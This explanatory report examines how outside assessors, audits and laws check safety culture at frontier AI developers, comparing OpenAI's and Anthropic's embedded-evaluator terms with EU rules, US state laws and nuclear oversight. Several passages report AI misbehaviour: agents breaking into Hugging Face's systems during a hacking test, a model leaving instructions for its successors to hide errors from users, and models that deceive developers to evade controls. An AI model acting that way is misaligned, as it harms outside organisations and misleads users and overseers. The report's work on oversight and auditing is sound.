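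In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Insecure jobs and company incentives limited what people could do about these concerns, and even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve them. This helps explain why someone might notice a problem and not press it. But the participants worked in many kinds of organisation, and their concerns ranged from simple bugs to military uses, so an assessor can't use the results to estimate how often staff at a frontier developer keep quiet about a dangerous model.

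The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, rates individual companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). A panel of experts grades them on public documents, test results and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower.

These grades are a useful check on what companies have published, but they measure culture only indirectly. The two companies with the best grades both had models that broke into other organisations' systems the following year, so a good grade isn't evidence that a developer can contain its agents. The grades could still be right, because more capable models can do more damage, and companies that disclose more will get better grades and also appear to have more incidents.

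### How the evidence fits Reason's five components

The evidence is strong for some parts of James Reason's account of safety culture and missing for others. It is strongest on informed culture. OpenAI has said that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know what the responders had learned eight days earlier. An assessor could test whether this has changed by picking recent alerts and asking the leaders responsible what they knew about them.

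The evidence on **learning culture** is mixed. OpenAI investigated the breach in detail, paused training and changed its procedures. But in early July it had fixed a security hole and restarted its tests without understanding the behaviour involved. Outsiders haven't checked whether the later corrections work, and the METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to examine them.

Less is known about **flexible culture**. In June, the decision stayed with on-call staff, although people who understood agents' behaviour might have judged it differently. The responders who now receive the most serious alerts can end an experiment themselves, which is closer to the practice on aircraft carriers. To learn whether they can really use this power, an assessor would need to find someone junior who had used it and ask what happened afterwards.

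On **reporting culture**, the late-May observation shows only that somebody noticed. OpenAI hasn't publicly established whether the team reported what it saw, who received the report or whether anyone replied. Resignation essays are poor substitutes for records of internal reports, because a company with a good reporting culture would hear most of these criticisms before the writers resigned.

Least is known about **just culture**. By July 2025 OpenAI had published a policy that protects people who raise concerns, but a policy doesn't show how managers behave. The investigations of the breach didn't examine how OpenAI treated the staff who let the June run continue. If those staff would pass Reason's substitution test, meaning that equally qualified colleagues would probably have done the same in their position, punishing them would mainly teach their colleagues not to report their own mistakes.

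## How are outside assessors examining the leading AI companies?

Outsiders need to read internal records and talk to employees to find out how a developer treats staff who report mistakes. Until the autumn of 2026, AI companies mostly gave outside researchers models to test instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests of GPT-5 for deception and hacking ability. Testing a model reveals little about the organisation that built it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to let assessors work inside the company, but on very different terms.

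### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out a detailed plan for independent audits of AI developers. Auditors would use non-public information to check developers' claims about safety and security, and would compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

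The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can pass its tests and still do damage if staff run it on a poorly isolated network. That is roughly what happened in the Hugging Face incident, and an audit of only the released products would have missed it.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Unlike an integrity level, an AAL describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

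| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on its statements | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
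| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough evidence to rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. This could include the models' internals, the training process, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company divides its computing power. An auditor could use the computing records to check whether OpenAI gave its Superalignment team the share it had promised. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could examine the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

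Brundage and colleagues list safety culture among the things that change slowly, so under their proposal auditors would assess it in depth from time to time. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as how a model responds to customers. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true.

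An auditor could judge culture by comparing written policy with records and interviews. For example, if a policy lets any safety researcher pause a training run, the auditor could check the records to see whether anyone had done so, and ask researchers whether they had wanted to pause a run but thought it would damage their careers. The auditor would still have to rely heavily on judgement.

The proposal also tries to keep auditors independent of the companies they examine. Auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Another body would oversee them, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. The Gujarat experiment, in which centrally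 paid auditors reported pollution more honestly, supports changing how auditors are paid.

The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could get more work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to examine its claims about demand for audits carefully. Their involvement doesn't weaken the argument against letting companies check themselves, which the Boeing case supports independently.

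### What OpenAI's assessors may examine

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to Mowshowitz's account of the announcements, the organisations' tasks and limits are quite narrow.

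| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
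| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within the agreed run, so it can look for problems that OpenAI's tests weren't designed to find. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, although it also plans to publish what it learns. Its work looks more like first-party consultancy than independent assessment.

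Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo will get relevant code, data and training-run results, including the available records of the model's reasoning. Apollo can also question versions of a model saved partway through training, which is useful because the final version may no longer show how a bad habit developed. OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its successors to hide errors from users.

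OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

### Who may talk to the staff?

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report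 the refusal.

The rule on confirmation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember a meeting. The approved list is harder to defend. In the labelling example, the assessor interviewed the junior engineer alone, but under Apollo's terms, an employee who isn't on the list can't have that conversation without the company's knowledge.

Choosing who gets interviewed can also hide a problem without anyone lying. Suppose 100 people work on a training run and five of them know about a serious fault. An assessor who interviews 20 people at random has a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five, but that chance could be zero if the company chooses the 20.

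Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could be particularly good evidence about culture because people wrote them at the time, mostly for each other. They might show, for example, why on-call staff let a hacking test continue two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

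Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, approves each member of their teams. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

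OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that there is a process for getting OpenAI's statement on things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for judging its safety claims.

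There are no standards, but Altman had already described the access he would give. Employees can normally talk to their colleagues without asking permission.

Some former employees made the same complaint. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni wrote that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left, and that he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, the three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz doesn't establish whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

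Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessors might still come across evidence, such as monitoring records showing that staff ignored an alert. But judging OpenAI's safety culture would require a different assignment, in which the assessors could freely choose whom to interview. Mowshowitz nonetheless welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

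### How Anthropic's programme differs

Anthropic has started giving one organisation, METR, much broader access, similar to an employee's. It announced the change in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

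Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish.
- At the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, apart from redactions.
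- At the top tier, where METR is, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has more to lose from a damaging report than a non-profit funded by donations.

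Judged by its stated purpose, Anthropic's programme comes closer to examining safety culture than OpenAI's four assignments do. Embedded evaluators are supposed to watch how people make decisions, talk directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Whether the programme fulfils that purpose will depend on whether METR reports on those subjects and whether Anthropic accepts what it writes. Reuters reported earlier that both companies sought significant control over publication, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

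METR has published two assessments based on high-level access to Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR used internal data and interviews with researchers to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

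METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what had caused the speed-up would help other companies go faster and make the risks worse. This is plausible, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction.

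In the other assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An assessor with no right to publish might have raised this doubt only in private. The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic lets an assessor disagree with it publicly.

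### What European law requires

Developers choose whether to admit embedded assessors, but the law imposes some safety duties on them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms from very capable models) and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

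The code's safety and security chapter includes a measure on a "healthy risk culture". Senior managers should explain the company's safety framework to staff, and staff should be able to challenge decisions about systemic risk. People who assess risks should be independent enough, and their incentives shouldn't encourage them to underestimate danger. The code also lists signs of a healthy culture, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and records showing that they use internal reporting channels and that managers act on the reports.

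These signs are similar to those in the ISO 26262 annex on safety culture, but the code covers AI developers directly. They also share the weaknesses of other culture measures, and a company that runs its own survey can choose the questions. An inspector should ask for the full results by team and for examples of reports that changed a decision.

Under the code, outside evaluators should also test the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. These tests cover only the models, so a company can satisfy this part of the code without letting anyone audit its management.

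The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers whether or not a developer has agreed to embedded assessments.

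### State laws, the White House accord and federal override

American states have mostly started by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report certain incidents, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. It also protects some employees who report dangers. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report covered incidents within 72 hours.

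Under Illinois's SB 315, independent audits of frontier developers start in 2028. Their value will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and whether the auditors may interview staff freely, both of which were issues at OpenAI. The delay gives auditors time to develop methods, but models and companies could change a lot before then.

Two California bills deal with AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general recognise private organisations that certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries and damage. That protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Neither bill, in those versions, would have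 required frontier developers to be audited.

The federal government has relied on promises. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. But an assessment that OpenAI arranges, on terms it has negotiated, can satisfy the accord without meeting the standard of an independent audit. A company that ignored the accord would not be breaking a safety law, although a state can sue over promises that mislead the public.

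Federal law could also override the state rules. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation to override them. The order can't repeal Illinois's audit requirement by itself, but Congress could override the requirement and set a weaker federal rule or none at all.

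### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Assessors also need to know when something has gone wrong, which they could learn from mandatory incident reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that current rules don't reliably provide this information. California officials said the Hugging Face incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

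The wording of SB 53 helps to explain this. Loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The breach injured nobody and caused no damage on that scale.

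Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only outside tests designed to produce this behaviour, and only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Officials decided that the incident with the Hugging Face agents fell below this threshold. The agents arguably came close, since the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, but the condition about catastrophic risk is open to much disagreement.

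A threshold this high defeats much of the purpose of incident reporting, which is to give warning before anyone gets hurt. Under SB 53, the first loss of control that a developer has to report could be a fatal one, even if harmless ones preceded it.

OpenAI notified the European authorities. Under the code of practice, a company should send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. But as GovAI explains, the European rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. Other companies can therefore keep using the same unsafe test setup even after a regulator learns of an incident.

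Kara recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up checks that developers have fixed the problem. Preserving data is important because the METR and Redwood researchers twice found gaps in the data on the July breach.

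To encourage early and candid reports, Kara suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences. As with just culture, the protection would need limits. A company that promptly reports an unexpected escape deserves protection more than one that ignored three alerts and reported only after the victim complained.

### Comparison with nuclear and aviation practice

An assessor's independence depends on its access as well as its funding. Donations fund METR, which accepts no money from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It does, however, use a significant amount of free computing credit from developers. A greater weakness is that it can't enter a company without an invitation. If a company withdrew METR's access because of a critical report, METR couldn't do the next one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)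 has a stronger position, because a power company can't replace government inspectors with friendlier ones.

Outside assessors' access varies more between AI companies than between American nuclear plants. The NRC stations resident inspectors at the plants, where they can walk around and watch people work. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is fairly close to this, though some information remains off limits. OpenAI's approved lists and narrow assignments are further from the NRC's approach than a visit by an IAEA team, which covers the whole plant.

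Publication terms have improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a trial assessment across several companies, and the participating companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic's later terms let METR challenge redactions publicly. This is more open than INPO's private ratings, but the public still can't see the underlying evidence and depends on METR's account of it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, so that at least someone outside management can check the reasoning.

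**Power to stop work** is the weakest part of the AI arrangements. Under the published terms, no assessor embedded at OpenAI or Anthropic has authority to halt a training run or block a release. They can warn managers and, within limits, the public. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but that power is much less useful against a dangerous test before release, which is when the Hugging Face breach occurred.

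Nuclear regulators can act on how people work as well as on faulty equipment. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, even though there had been no accident. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff.
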